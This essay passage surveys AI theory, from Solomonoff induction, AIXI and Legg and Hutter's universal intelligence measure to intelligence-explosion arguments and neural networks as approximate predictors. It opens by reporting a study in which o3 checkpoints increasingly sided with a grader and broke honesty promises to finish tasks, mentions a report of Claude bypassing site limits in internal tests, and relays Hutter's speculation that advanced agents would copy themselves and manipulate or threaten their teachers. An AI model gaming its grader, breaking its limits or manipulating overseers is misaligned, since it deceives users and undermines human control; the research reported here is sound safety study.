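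Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one way of writing code and users prefer the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Then they gave both copies the same tasks and calculated

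gap = R(grader prefers *f*, users prefer not-*f*) − R(grader prefers not-*f*, users prefer *f*),

where R is how often a copy's code has the feature *f*, such as double quotation marks. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. For most comparisons they converted the rates to log-odds, so that a rate near 0% or 100% would not hide an effect.

Researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided with the grader more. In another test, the model could either keep an explicit promise to be honest or break it to complete a task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents said that the grader rewarded completing the task, and 9% when they said that the grader rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.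 Changing what the grader supposedly rewarded therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and 68 in the late one.

This is good evidence that training can produce a motive nobody asked for, if "motive" means something that steers behaviour across different situations. It doesn't show whether the model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and Højmark and colleagues say their definition covers both. The results come from coding tasks and from versions of the model without the safety training a product would normally get. They aren't evidence for or against consciousness, since a program can adjust its output to a grader's preferences without enjoying approval.

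The finding also creates a problem for Schroeder's design. In training, a machine with its sense of self fixed on its user would behave just like one whose only goal was a high score for good service. Its makers might not discover which they had built until the user wanted something the grader didn't reward.

### Ethical and legal barriers

Stross called the ethical status of conscious software a "huge show-stopper". He asked whether it would be genocide to evolve software towards consciousness with genetic algorithms, which discard the less successful candidates in each generation.

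The law has not yet stopped any AI development on these grounds. Companies delete, copy and retrain models without asking a court's permission. The European Union's AI Act protects people's health, safety and rights but does not cover the welfare of machines. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, so courts there would be unlikely to award maintenance to the abandoned software project Stross describes.

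These laws could change if people came to believe that some machines can suffer. For now, the restrictions come from concern about what machines do to others. Prokerala reports that the White House directed AI firms to secure their systems after the incidents on government websites. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. At least one company has therefore accepted a limit on its models despite the competition Vinge described.

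## The mathematical route through Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Stross's doubts about human-equivalent AI concern human bodies and human motives. They matter less if somebody can define general intelligence without mentioning people, because engineers then have a target other than the human mind. Marcus Hutter offered such a definition in 2000 with AIXI, the ideal agent mentioned in the 2011 discussion of Stross's post. Hutter built AIXI on a theory of prediction by Ray Solomonoff, who later set out the halving series. Solomonoff devised the theory in 1960, after attending the 1956 Dartmouth meeting where AI got its name, according to Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (2026).

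### Explanations as programs

Infinitely many explanations fit any finite run of data. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) gives an example of the kind used in intelligence tests. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 seems to continue with 10, because the *k*th number is 2*k*. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 gives the same four numbers, followed by 58. People choose 10 because its rule is simpler, a preference known as Occam's razor.

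Solomonoff found a way to make "simpler" exact:

1. Write the data as a string of 0s and 1s.
2. Count as a possible explanation every program whose output begins with that string. The programs run on a universal Turing machine, meaning one that can run any program.
3. Measure the length *l* of each program in bits.
4. Give each program the weight 2^(−*l*), so that every extra bit halves the weight.
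5. When new data arrive, discard the programs that contradict them.
6. To predict the next symbol, add up the weights of the surviving programs that continue with 0, and do the same for those that continue with 1. The probability of each symbol is its share of the combined weight.

A program's weight is the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin once for each bit. A particular 3-bit program, for example, has a weight of 1/8. The machine accepts no program that is the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1.

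Solomonoff's method predicts using every program that fits the evidence, not just the shortest. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, traces this to Epicurus, who taught that one should keep all hypotheses consistent with the evidence. Including the longer programs can change the prediction, since sixteen 8-bit programs that agree together have twice the weight of a single 5-bit program that disagrees with them.

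The method also covers sources that involve chance. No short program can list the results of a thousand coin tosses, but a very short one can give the probability of each result.

### An example with three programs

The full method uses infinitely many programs, but three are enough to show how it works.

| Program | Length | Weight | Share before any data | Share after 010101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
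| All zeros | 3 bits | 1/8 | 79.9% | 0% |
| Alternate 0 and 1 | 5 bits | 1/32 | 20.0% | 99.2% |
| 010101, then ones for ever | 12 bits | 1/4096 | 0.2% | 0.8% |

The all-zeros program starts with the most weight, but the second symbol rules it out. The alternating program is seven bits shorter than the 12-bit program, so it has 2⁷ = 128 times the weight. That gives it 128/129 of the remaining weight, or about 99.2%. Both remaining programs fit all six symbols, so the difference in weight comes entirely from their lengths.

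The method now gives a 99.2% probability that the next symbol is 0. If a 1 appears instead, the alternating program is ruled out and the 12-bit program gets all the weight. In the full method, some of that weight would go to other programs that fit the data, such as one that repeats 0101011 for ever.

Someone who has to act on a prediction also needs to know what each outcome is worth. Suppose one bet pays 1 if the alternating program is true, and another pays 10 if the 12-bit program is true. Their expected values are

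1 × 128/129 ≈ 0.992 and 10 × 1/129 ≈ 0.078.

The first bet is much better. The second would have to pay more than 128 to beat it.

Sometimes it is right to act on the less likely possibility. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) imagine a patient with a 10% chance of cancer. They assign a loss of 1 to a missed cancer and 0.01 to a false alarm. Assuming that the patient is healthy then has an expected loss of 0.1, while assuming cancer has an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009.

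### How accurate the predictions are

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the method's total error has a limit, however long the data go on. Let μ be the true source of the data, and *K*(μ) the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Let M(1 | *x*) be the probability the method gives to a 1 after the data *x*, and μ(1 | *x*) the true probability. Then, in the form given in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*,

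Σ E[(M(1 | *x*) − μ(1 | *x*))²] ≤ ½ × *K*(μ) × ln 2 ≈ 0.35 × *K*(μ).

E is the average over the sequences the source might produce, and the sum covers every prediction the method will ever make. An endless series of errors can have a finite total only if the errors shrink towards zero.

If the shortest description of the source takes 1,000 bits, the total squared error is at most about 347, even after a trillion predictions. Over the first million predictions, the average squared error is at most 0.00035, which means the method's probability typically differs from the true one by about two percentage points.

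When the source involves no chance, one can count the method's wrong guesses instead. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a limit on that count of just under 1.4 times the length, in bits, of any program that generates the sequence. With a 5-bit program, the method would guess wrong at most six times, however long the sequence ran.

Rathmanner and Hutter describe a related limit on the total probability that the method gives to wrong symbols. The total can't exceed ln(1/*w*), where *w* is the true program's starting share. In the three-program example, if the alternating program is true, *w* is about 0.2 and the limit is 1.61. The method gives a probability of 0.80 to the wrong symbol at the second step, 0.008 at the seventh and none after that. The total is 0.81, about half the limit.

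These limits are weak for complicated sources when there is little data. If the shortest description of the source takes a billion bits, the total squared error could reach nearly 350 million. In *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, Solomonoff considers a system that has answered many algebra questions and suddenly faces linguistics questions. Its errors will increase again, because a source that can answer both kinds of question has a longer description than one that can answer only algebra questions.

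The result also assumes that some program describes the source. Legg and Hutter see no evidence that the physical universe violates this assumption, though the assumption would fail if Penrose were right that human thought is not computable.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Nothing guarantees a simple world, but the method can learn to predict without one, because Rathmanner and Hutter's limit holds for any starting shares, as long as the true explanation gets more than zero. If the 12-bit program were true in the example, the limit would rise from 1.61 to 6.46 but still be finite. A preference for short programs therefore affects how fast the method learns, not whether it does. Some preference is also unavoidable, since infinitely many explanations can't have equal shares that add up to 1.

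### From prediction to action

Solomonoff's method predicts observations without affecting them, whereas an agent's actions change what happens next. In each cycle of Hutter's theory, the agent acts and its environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. Rewards can express many goals. For chess, the reward could be 1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 at all other times. Legg and Hutter note that people train animals such as dogs in much the same way, because they can't explain the goal in words.

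Hutter gives the simplest version of AIXI in one line. In the notation used here, curly brackets show what each "max" or Σ ranges over:

*a*ₖ = arg max{*a*ₖ} Σ{*o*ₖ*r*ₖ} … max{*a*ₘ} Σ{*o*ₘ*r*ₘ} (*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ) × Σ{*q* : U(*q*, *a*₁…*a*ₘ) = *o*₁*r*₁…*o*ₘ*r*ₘ} 2^(−ℓ(*q*))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *k* and *m* | The present cycle and the last cycle of the agent's life |
| *a*ₖ | The action the agent takes now |
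| *o*ₖ and *r*ₖ | The observation and reward that follow |
| *q* | A program that might be the agent's environment |
| U | The universal machine, which runs *q* on the agent's actions and outputs observations and rewards |
| ℓ(*q*) | The length of *q* in bits |
| *r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ | The total reward from now until the end |
| Σ{*o*ₖ*r*ₖ} | A sum over everything the environment might return in this cycle |
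| max and arg max | The highest value any action can reach, and the action that reaches it |

The equation is easiest to read from the right. The last sum applies Solomonoff's weighting to environments. It adds up the weights of all the programs that would produce a particular history, both past and future, if the agent took a particular series of actions. AIXI learns because programs that contradict the past drop out of the sum. The equation then multiplies the sum by the reward the future would bring.

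The rest of the equation describes planning. It takes the maximum over the agent's actions, because the agent chooses them, and a weighted sum over the environment's possible responses, because the agent doesn't control those. The two operations alternate from the last cycle back to the present, much as a chess player works backwards through possible moves and replies.

This can make exploration worthwhile. In an invented example, an agent has two buttons, and only two programs fit its history. The left button gives a reward of 0.5 in both programs. The right button gives no reward in the 5-bit program, which has 80% of the weight because it is shorter, and a reward of 1 in the 7-bit program.

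With one press remaining, the left button is worth 0.5 and the right one only 0.2, so AIXI presses left. With ten presses remaining, always pressing left brings 5. Pressing right once shows which program is true. There is a 20% chance that the 7-bit program is true, in which case AIXI keeps pressing right and earns 10 in total. There is an 80% chance that the first press earns nothing, and AIXI then earns 4.5 from nine presses on the left. The expected total is 2 + 3.6 = 5.6, so AIXI tries the right button. With fewer than four presses remaining, always pressing left has the higher expected total. AIXI needs no added curiosity, because its equation already includes the future value of what it might learn.

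AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward, averaged over all computable environments with these weights (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, *From AGI to ASI*, 2026). Other agents can do better in particular environments. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each. You get the note if you say yes, and he keeps it if you say no. By the thirteenth note any intelligent player says yes, and the man pulls out a gun and shoots. AIXI would probably have been shot too, while a less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might have said no and lived. In this theory, intelligence means choosing what is most likely to succeed given what one knows.

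Starting weights also matter more for an agent than for an observer. An observer with poor weights still sees the evidence needed to correct them, but an agent that expects terrible punishment for trying something new may never try it and so never find out that it was wrong.

The theory doesn't strictly need rewards. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to other utility functions, so that an agent could value outcomes directly instead of collecting a reward signal.

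### A scale with no special place for people

Hutter and Shane Legg, now both at Google DeepMind, turned the theory into a measure of intelligence. They started from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which they had distilled from definitions by psychologists and other experts. Their formal version is

Υ(π) = Σ{μ in E} 2^(−*K*(μ)) × V(π, μ).

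Here π is the agent and μ an environment. E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, and *K*(μ) is again the length of the shortest program that describes μ. Υ, the agent's *universal intelligence*, is a weighted sum of its expected rewards across all environments in E, with simpler environments counting for more.

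Legg and Hutter use the formula to rank some simple agents. One that acts at random scores very low. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, also scores very low, because it can only play chess. A program that records which action brought the most reward after each observation scores higher than either. One that remembers two cycles scores higher still, and one that also plans two cycles ahead scores higher again, because it can learn to climb a playground slide for the reward of sliding down. AIXI has the highest possible score. This is not independent evidence in AIXI's favour, because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an earlier ranking that Hutter had constructed to match AIXI's equations.

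People have a score too, but nobody knows what it is, and nothing in the formula changes at that score. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in extremely simple environments. They are less sure about complex ones, because much of the brain is specialised for processing human sensory input, and they wonder whether some machine learning algorithms might be close behind.

Because Υ is a weighted sum, a machine could exceed the human score without being human-equivalent, as in the earlier example of arithmetic and conversation. It would only have to do well enough in the simplest environments to make up for doing worse than people in the rest.

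Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that there is any neutral way to weight different environments. Legg and Hutter's formula is an attempt to supply one. It avoids favouring any species or culture, but it favours simplicity to an extreme degree. If the shortest description of chess took 1,000 bits, its weight would be about 10⁻³⁰¹, and perfect chess would add practically nothing to an agent's score, Υ. The same applies to medicine, law and everything else people do in a complicated world. An agent could therefore greatly increase its Υ without getting better at the work that Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers.

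Genewein and colleagues mention that the definition might be repaired by counting only tasks of present or future human interest, or by giving them extra weight. A hard restriction would remove many of AIXI's guarantees. It would also bring people back into the definition, but only as judges of which tasks matter, not as a model of how to do them.

### What the definition establishes

The mathematical route rests on the claim that general intelligence can be defined exactly without reference to human psychology. AIXI's equation has no terms for a body, emotions, language or a sense of self. If AIXI counts as intelligent, it can't be true by definition that an intelligent machine must resemble a person. This addresses part of Stross's exchange with the reader who asked about the human template, because the brain is not the only available model of intelligence.

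The claim doesn't show how to build anything. No program can calculate AIXI's actions exactly, and Hutter calls it "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm". Genewein and colleagues compare it to thermodynamics, which doesn't immediately yield a recipe for a modern combustion engine. Similarly, perfect play in chess is easy to define by a search of every possible game to its end, but that definition doesn't show how to build a program that can beat a master.

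The definition therefore removes one reason for ruling out superintelligence without a human-equivalent stage but, like Anissimov's comparison with aircraft, it doesn't show how likely such a route is. It also doesn't answer the 2011 objection that approximating AIXI may be much harder than understanding people.

Hutter expects AIXI to be creative, reason logically and form associations, because these abilities help an agent collect rewards. But as of 2012, most such claims had no proof.

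AIXI would also begin with almost no knowledge of our world. Hutter imagines giving an AIXI brain to ASIMO, Honda's humanoid robot. The robot would have to learn to see, speak and move from scratch, and without a teacher at the start it would run out of battery. This supports the claim that a machine mind needs a childhood, even for the mathematical ideal, though the childhood need not be a human one, since the equation works with any set of actions and observations.

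### Hutter on the intelligence explosion

Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) applied the theory to the Singularity. He agreed with nearly everything in Chalmers's 2010 paper but thought Chalmers had avoided saying what intelligence is. Without a definition, he argued, it isn't clear what it would mean for intelligence to explode.

Hutter defined intelligence without reference to people, but they still figure in his account of the Singularity. The argument for a Singularity that he found most compelling, the halving series, starts when machines reach human equivalence. To make the discussion concrete, he suggested picturing a virtual world whose first inhabitants are copies of human minds. This account is consistent with his definition, which doesn't determine which machines will come first, but the paper therefore offers no argument against the necessity premise.

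Its main argument is that a speed explosion need not be an intelligence explosion. If a whole virtual world runs faster, its inhabitants speed up along with their surroundings and notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. To people outside, the activity becomes too fast to follow and may eventually look like random noise, because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from noise. In that case, neither group would experience an intelligence explosion.

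The argument works best for a virtual world that doesn't interact with the outside. If its inhabitants designed medicines or power stations for the people outside, those people could judge the results without understanding the reasoning behind them. Hutter also considers a virtual world that expands by turning more and more matter into computers. People outside would notice that, because it would outcompete them for resources.

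Speeding up only the agent, by contrast, gives it more time to think about each observation. Hutter expects its decisions to improve, though perhaps only up to a point, since there may be a limit to what anyone can work out from a fixed amount of information. This supports the doubt Vinge raised, with his example of a sped-up dog mind, about whether speed alone can produce a mind that is better in kind.

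Υ also has a maximum, but that doesn't by itself rule out an intelligence explosion. In a world that consisted only of tic-tac-toe, nobody could be more intelligent than a player who never makes a mistake, however fast computers became. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but no machine can search every game to the end, so players can keep getting closer to perfection without reaching it.

Changing the scale can remove the maximum. If perfect play has an intelligence *I* of 1, one could measure 1/(1 − *I*) instead. Scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 then become 10, 100 and 1,000, and the perfect score becomes infinite. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible for chess, but says that even a tiny advantage on that scale could decide which of two very advanced agents survives. Knowing that a maximum exists is therefore not enough to tell how much a further gain would matter.

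How far people are below the maximum matters more. If they are already close to it, machines could become faster and better informed than people but never incomprehensibly more intelligent. Hutter doubts that people are that close but says he can't rule it out. He points out that people are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, and that the difference isn't just speed. He sees no good argument that the series ends with us. If it did, Vinge's conditional would fail in its strong sense, and superintelligence would be unlikely whether or not it had to pass through human-equivalent AI.

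Hutter expects competition for computing resources to favour ever more intelligent agents, perhaps leading to a society whose members come as close to AIXI as their computers allow. He suggests studying AIXI's equations to learn how such agents would behave. His own informal answers, which resemble Omohundro's drives, are that the agents would probably improve themselves, copy themselves when copies served their goals, and manipulate or threaten their teachers to get more reward. He thinks a technological explosion that deserves to be called a singularity might happen this century. He thinks the most likely obstacle is that people won't want to bring one about, though he doesn't consider this very likely.

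Fourteen years later, *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein and colleagues including Hutter and Legg, treats AIXI as the end point of a continuum of machine intelligence. They use "AGI" for a machine at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and expect the first one to be superhuman at many tasks already. A superintelligence, by their definition, must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. They think progress is unlikely to stop at or near human level, and expect any limit to come from diminishing returns or a shortage of computing power. They acknowledge that AIXI theory has not been the main force behind modern AI, and that somebody may build a superintelligence before anyone connects the theory to practice.

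## Whether the mathematics can become a working machine

In the 2011 discussion of Stross's post, one participant objected that usefully approximating AIXI would be much harder than understanding human intelligence. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, weighs every program that could be producing its observations, and plans its actions to get the most reward. If the objection is right, an exact definition of intelligence like AIXI won't help engineers skip the human-equivalent stage, because they will have understood human intelligence first.

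### Why no computer can run AIXI

Calculating AIXI's next action requires adding up the weights of all the programs that fit the agent's history. In general, the only way to learn what a program prints is to run it. Suppose a program prints the first thousand symbols correctly and then runs for a year without printing anything. It may print the next symbol tomorrow, or it may be stuck in an endless loop. Turing proved that no method can tell these cases apart for every program, so nobody can be sure they have found all the programs that fit.

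Longer runs give better estimates. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes a procedure whose answers eventually settle on AIXI's action, though nobody could know when they had. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, showed that even this does not work for the standard definition when the agent's future is unlimited. One difficulty is that when two actions have exactly the same value, either will do, but there may be no finite calculation that can show the values are equal and not just very close.

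Leike and Hutter solved this by accepting any action whose value is within a small margin of the best. They also used a definition of future reward that doesn't assume the agent will survive forever. The answers then settle eventually, but there is still no sign that they have.

### The price of trying every program

Hutter also designed a version that a computer could run in principle. AIXI*tl* considers only programs of at most *l* bits and gives each of them *t* steps of computing time per decision. Each program has to propose an action and estimate the reward it will bring. The method works as follows:

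1. Go through every possible mathematical proof up to a fixed length, and keep the programs that some proof shows will never overestimate their reward.
2. Discard any program longer than *l* bits.
3. Run all the remaining programs for up to *t* steps each. A program that doesn't finish in time gets an estimate of zero.
4. Take the action that comes with the highest estimate.
5. Observe the result and go back to step 3.

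If some program of length at most *l*, taking at most *t* steps per decision, is as capable as a person and can justify its choices by proof, AIXI*tl* will do at least as well. But AIXI*tl* needs on the order of *t* × 2^*l* steps for each decision.

If *l* is 100 bits, about as much information as twelve typed characters, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs to try. A supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need 40,000 years to run each one for a single step. If *t* is a million steps, one decision takes 40 billion years, about three times the age of the universe. The preparation in step 1 takes even longer, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program. With proofs of 1,000 bits, there are about 10³⁰¹ candidates to check.

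Faster computers hardly help, since doubling their speed adds only one bit to *l*. If speed doubles every two years, going from 100-bit to 1,000-bit programs takes 1,800 years. Vinge's half-serious law, that software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power, fits AIXI*tl* exactly.

The method also rejects programs that make good choices but lack a proof that their estimates are never too high. A chess program that finds strong moves from experience would fail at step 1 without such a proof.

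The 2011 objection is therefore right about AIXI*tl*, which is unusable in practice. But AIXI*tl* tries every program up to a certain length, while an approximation can try only programs of a kind that is easy to handle.

### An agent that learned small games

Such an approximation already existed when the participant made the objection. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) replaced AIXI's two computationally demanding parts, the sum over all programs and the search through all possible futures.

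Their agent uses *context trees* instead of all programs. Each tree predicts the next bit of the agent's experience from the most recent bits. A simple tree might give a 90% chance of another 1 if the last bit was a 1, but also use the bit before it if the last bit was a 0. Simpler trees get more weight, much as shorter programs do in Solomonoff's method. There are 26 tree shapes that use at most the last three bits, and 458,330 that use at most the last five. An existing technique, context tree weighting, combines the predictions of all of them, and its running time grows only in proportion to how many bits back the trees can go. In most of the games, the agent used up to the last 96 bits.

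The agent plans by sampling possible futures, with more samples spent on the promising ones. In its version of the arcade game Pacman, it has four possible actions and can receive up to 2²⁴ combinations of observation and reward in each cycle. A full search four cycles ahead would have to consider up to 2¹⁰⁴ futures, or about 2 × 10³¹, but the agent simulated 500 while learning.

Veness and colleagues tested it on nine games without giving it the rules. It came close to the best possible play in eight of them, and it matched or beat two other learning programs. The table shows what it needed for some of the games.

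| Game | Cycles of experience | Simulated futures per decision | Search time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding cheese in a small maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 seconds |
| Listening for a tiger behind one of two doors | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 seconds |
| Tic-tac-toe against random moves | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 seconds |
| Poker with a deck of three cards | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 seconds |

In a harder version of the tiger game, the agent starts on a chair. It can learn where the tiger is only while sitting, and it has to stand before it can open a door. It gained an average of 3.97 points per cycle. When Veness and colleagues replaced its tree search with a simpler planner, it lost 0.97 points per cycle, so the original agent was using its ability to plan several steps ahead.

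The ninth game, Pacman, has about 10⁶⁰ states, and the agent could sense only nearby walls, food and ghosts. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts, but it didn't learn to chase them after eating a power pill. It also sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors.

These results count against the participant's comparison of AIXI to a Turing machine with an infinite tape, since the theory did guide the design of a working program. But the program is efficient because it leaves out nearly all of the explanations that make AIXI general. Veness and colleagues thought it was unrealistic to expect the program to cope with real images or sound. They also had to make it try random actions during learning, because it couldn't plan far enough ahead to account for the benefit of exploring.

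No real program can fully match the ideal. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a 2018 finding by Sterkenburg that no computable approximation has any of the optimality properties of Solomonoff's method. Approximations can still improve on one another. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) introduces an agent that keeps the earlier agent's context trees but not its tree search. With limited computing power, the new agent outperformed the earlier one in every experiment.

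### Why powerful predictors have to be complex

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg asked whether a simple program could come close to Solomonoff's method. He allowed predictors unlimited time, memory and data, and counted a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stopped making mistakes. The complexity of a sequence or predictor is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Legg proved that, even with unlimited resources, a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself.

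The proof uses a program that runs the predictor on all the symbols so far and then prints the opposite of the prediction, so the predictor is wrong every time. This program consists of the predictor and a few extra instructions, so it is only slightly longer than the predictor. If the predictor takes 1,000 bits and the instructions take 50, the predictor fails on a sequence with a complexity of at most 1,050 bits. A predictor that learns every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits must therefore be about a million bits long. Solomonoff's method avoids this limit only because no program can run it and print the opposite of its predictions.

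Legg also proved that beyond some level of complexity, *n*, mathematicians can't show that any particular predictor has this power. If they could, somebody could write a program that goes through all possible proofs in order, stops at the first one showing that a predictor has this power at level *n*, and prints that predictor. The program would need only a fixed set of instructions and the number *n*. If *n* is a million, writing it down takes about 20 bits, so with 1,000 bits of instructions the whole program takes about 1,020. But by the first theorem, the predictor it prints can't be described in much less than a million bits, so no such proof can exist.

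Legg estimates that this limit begins at a complexity of around 1,000 bits. He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

The problematic sequences are extremely slow to compute. Legg shows that one short predictor can learn every sequence whose *n*th symbol takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to produce, once *n* is large enough. That probably includes anything an engineer would want to predict. But this predictor runs all programs up to a certain length, so it is as impractical as AIXI*tl*. Legg adds that the first theorem still holds if the measure of complexity includes computing time.

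A short learning program can produce a complex predictor by building up a large store of information from data, so the theorem doesn't mean that engineers have to write a million bits of clever code. If brains are computable, the theorem applies to them as well, so it doesn't make understanding people look like the easier route.

### Why the choice of language matters

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. This is a minor problem for prediction. A translator from one language to another has a fixed length, so changing the language changes the limit on total errors by only a fixed amount. Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that AIXI has no such guarantee.

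They start with any computable rule of behaviour, such as always doing nothing. They then describe a world that matches AIXI's ordinary expectations while the agent follows the rule, but never gives reward again once the agent breaks it. In a suitably chosen programming language, the program for this world is so short that it gets 100 times as much weight as all the ordinary possibilities together.

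While AIXI obeys, the punishing world and the ordinary possibilities lead to the same predictions, so no evidence can change their relative weights. If rewards range from 0 to 1, disobeying has an expected value of at most 1/101, or about 0.0099. If doing nothing is worth 0.02, AIXI will do nothing, even if another action would in fact bring a reward close to 1. It will keep doing nothing as long as it expects to get more than 0.01 that way.

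The bad language can look reasonable, since it can run any program from the ordinary language with only seven extra bits. Requiring a short translation in the opposite direction as well would only move the problem to the choice of comparison language, as Leike and Hutter point out. An earlier attempt to find a natural choice of language by comparing the lengths of translators also failed.

AIXI*tl* has a similar weakness. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes a "Gödel prior", a set of starting weights that stops AIXI*tl* from taking any action.

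The result also affects Υ, Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. For any computable behaviour, even doing nothing, some language gives it a score close to the maximum. AIXI has the highest score only if the measure and the agent use the same language, so the measure isn't neutral, though it still gives people no special place. Bennett (2025), in *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, concludes that nobody can judge how intelligent a piece of software is without considering the hardware that runs it and the world it acts in. This is a reason to take embodiment seriously, but it doesn't show that the body must be human.

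Making the agent explore more can help. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks one possible world at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if that world were real. Leike and Hutter warn that exploration can be dangerous. One agent they discuss eventually does well on average in every computable world, but it has to try actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

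Although no engineer would choose the language with the punishing world by accident, the result matters because the mathematics doesn't determine which starting assumptions are sensible. A working agent therefore has to get them from elsewhere. People get theirs partly from evolution, and language models largely from human writing.

### Neural networks as approximate universal predictors

A model that predicts data better could also compress it into a smaller file. If a language model gives the next word a probability of *p*, an ideal code can store that word in −log₂ *p* bits, so a word with a probability of 1/4 takes 2 bits and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes 10. Developers first train a language model to make the average number of bits per word, called the *log loss*, as small as possible.

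Solomonoff's method extends this to every computable pattern in the data. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to train neural networks to imitate it. They generated random programs, ran each for a limited time, and trained networks to predict the next symbol of the output. They didn't have to calculate Solomonoff's weights, because picking a program's bits at random produces shorter programs more often, in the proportion the weights require.

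With unlimited data, a large enough network and perfect training, the network's predictions would match Solomonoff's for programs up to the chosen limits on length and running time. Raising those limits would bring the predictions closer to those of the full method. Grau-Moya and colleagues call the assumptions about the network and its training unrealistic, so they also ran experiments.

Larger networks did better. Some tests used sequences generated by context trees, for which context tree weighting is the best possible predictor. The largest networks of two kinds matched it, including transformers, the design behind today's language models. Large transformers trained on the output of random programs also did well on other prediction tasks, which suggests that they had learned generally useful patterns.

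A real network will always fall somewhat short of the ideal. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculated how much this matters. Let η be the network's extra log loss, in bits, over a whole sequence. Averaged over all possible sources of data, with simpler sources counting for more, the extra prediction error is at most a fixed multiple of η. But for a single source whose shortest description takes *K* bits, it can be of the order of

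η × 2^*K*.

If η is 0.001 and *K* is 10, this is about 1. If *K* is 30, it is about a million.

The proof uses a beginning that is rare according to the ideal method, say one sequence in a million. It changes the predictor to guess at random for the 10,000 symbols after that beginning and leaves it unchanged everywhere else. This increases the average loss by at most 10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.01 bits, which is hardly noticeable. But if a source always starts that way, the predictor makes 10,000 useless predictions in a row.

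Li and Teng think this helps explain why models can have excellent average scores and still fail badly on unusual tasks. It also supports adding training data for tasks that are rare but important. However, the formula describes the worst case and doesn't show that any actual language model is that bad.

### Guidance or hindsight

These results make it reasonable to describe a language model as a rough approximation of Solomonoff's method, but they don't show that the theory led to the models. Li and Teng start with the models' existing broad abilities and look for an explanation. Bennett gives most of the credit to scale, since better hardware let developers use far more data and much larger networks.

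The theory did point in the right direction early on. In 2006, long before there were capable chatbots, Hutter set up a prize for compressing text from Wikipedia, because he believed that better compression requires more intelligence. The success of models trained to predict text is some evidence that he was right. But he didn't know which kind of program would compress text so well, and he could not have worked it out from AIXI's equation.

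Calling a network an approximation of the ideal method also explains less than it seems to, because any program that predicts well will agree with that method on the data it predicts well, regardless of who designed it or why. The theory would deserve more credit if it led engineers to a method they would not otherwise have tried. Training on the output of random programs is a good candidate, and Li and Teng's analysis suggests that it could help with rare tasks, but developers would have to show that it improves their best models.

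The 2011 objection was wrong if language models count as useful approximations of the ideal, because developers built them without first understanding human intelligence. It has held up better if only programs derived from AIXI's equation count, since the best-known of these got only as far as playing Pacman fairly well. Even then, the comparison left out the method that made the most progress, which required neither a theory of the human mind nor a direct approximation of AIXI.

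### Momentum or fitness

The underlying dispute is whether intelligence has a simple theory. One side of an online debate argued that intelligence is more like biological fitness than momentum. An object's momentum is its mass times its velocity. Fitness is as central to biology as momentum is to physics, but no short equation gives an organism's fitness in terms of its traits, because fitness depends on the whole organism and its environment. If intelligence is similar, engineers can learn very little from a one-line definition such as AIXI's.

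The other side answered that fitness has a good definition, roughly the expected number of descendants, and that biologists routinely use mathematical models of evolution. There can be a fairly simple theory of how planets form continents even though no simple equation gives the coastline of Africa. Similarly, the general theory of intelligence may be simple even if a human brain is full of accidents.

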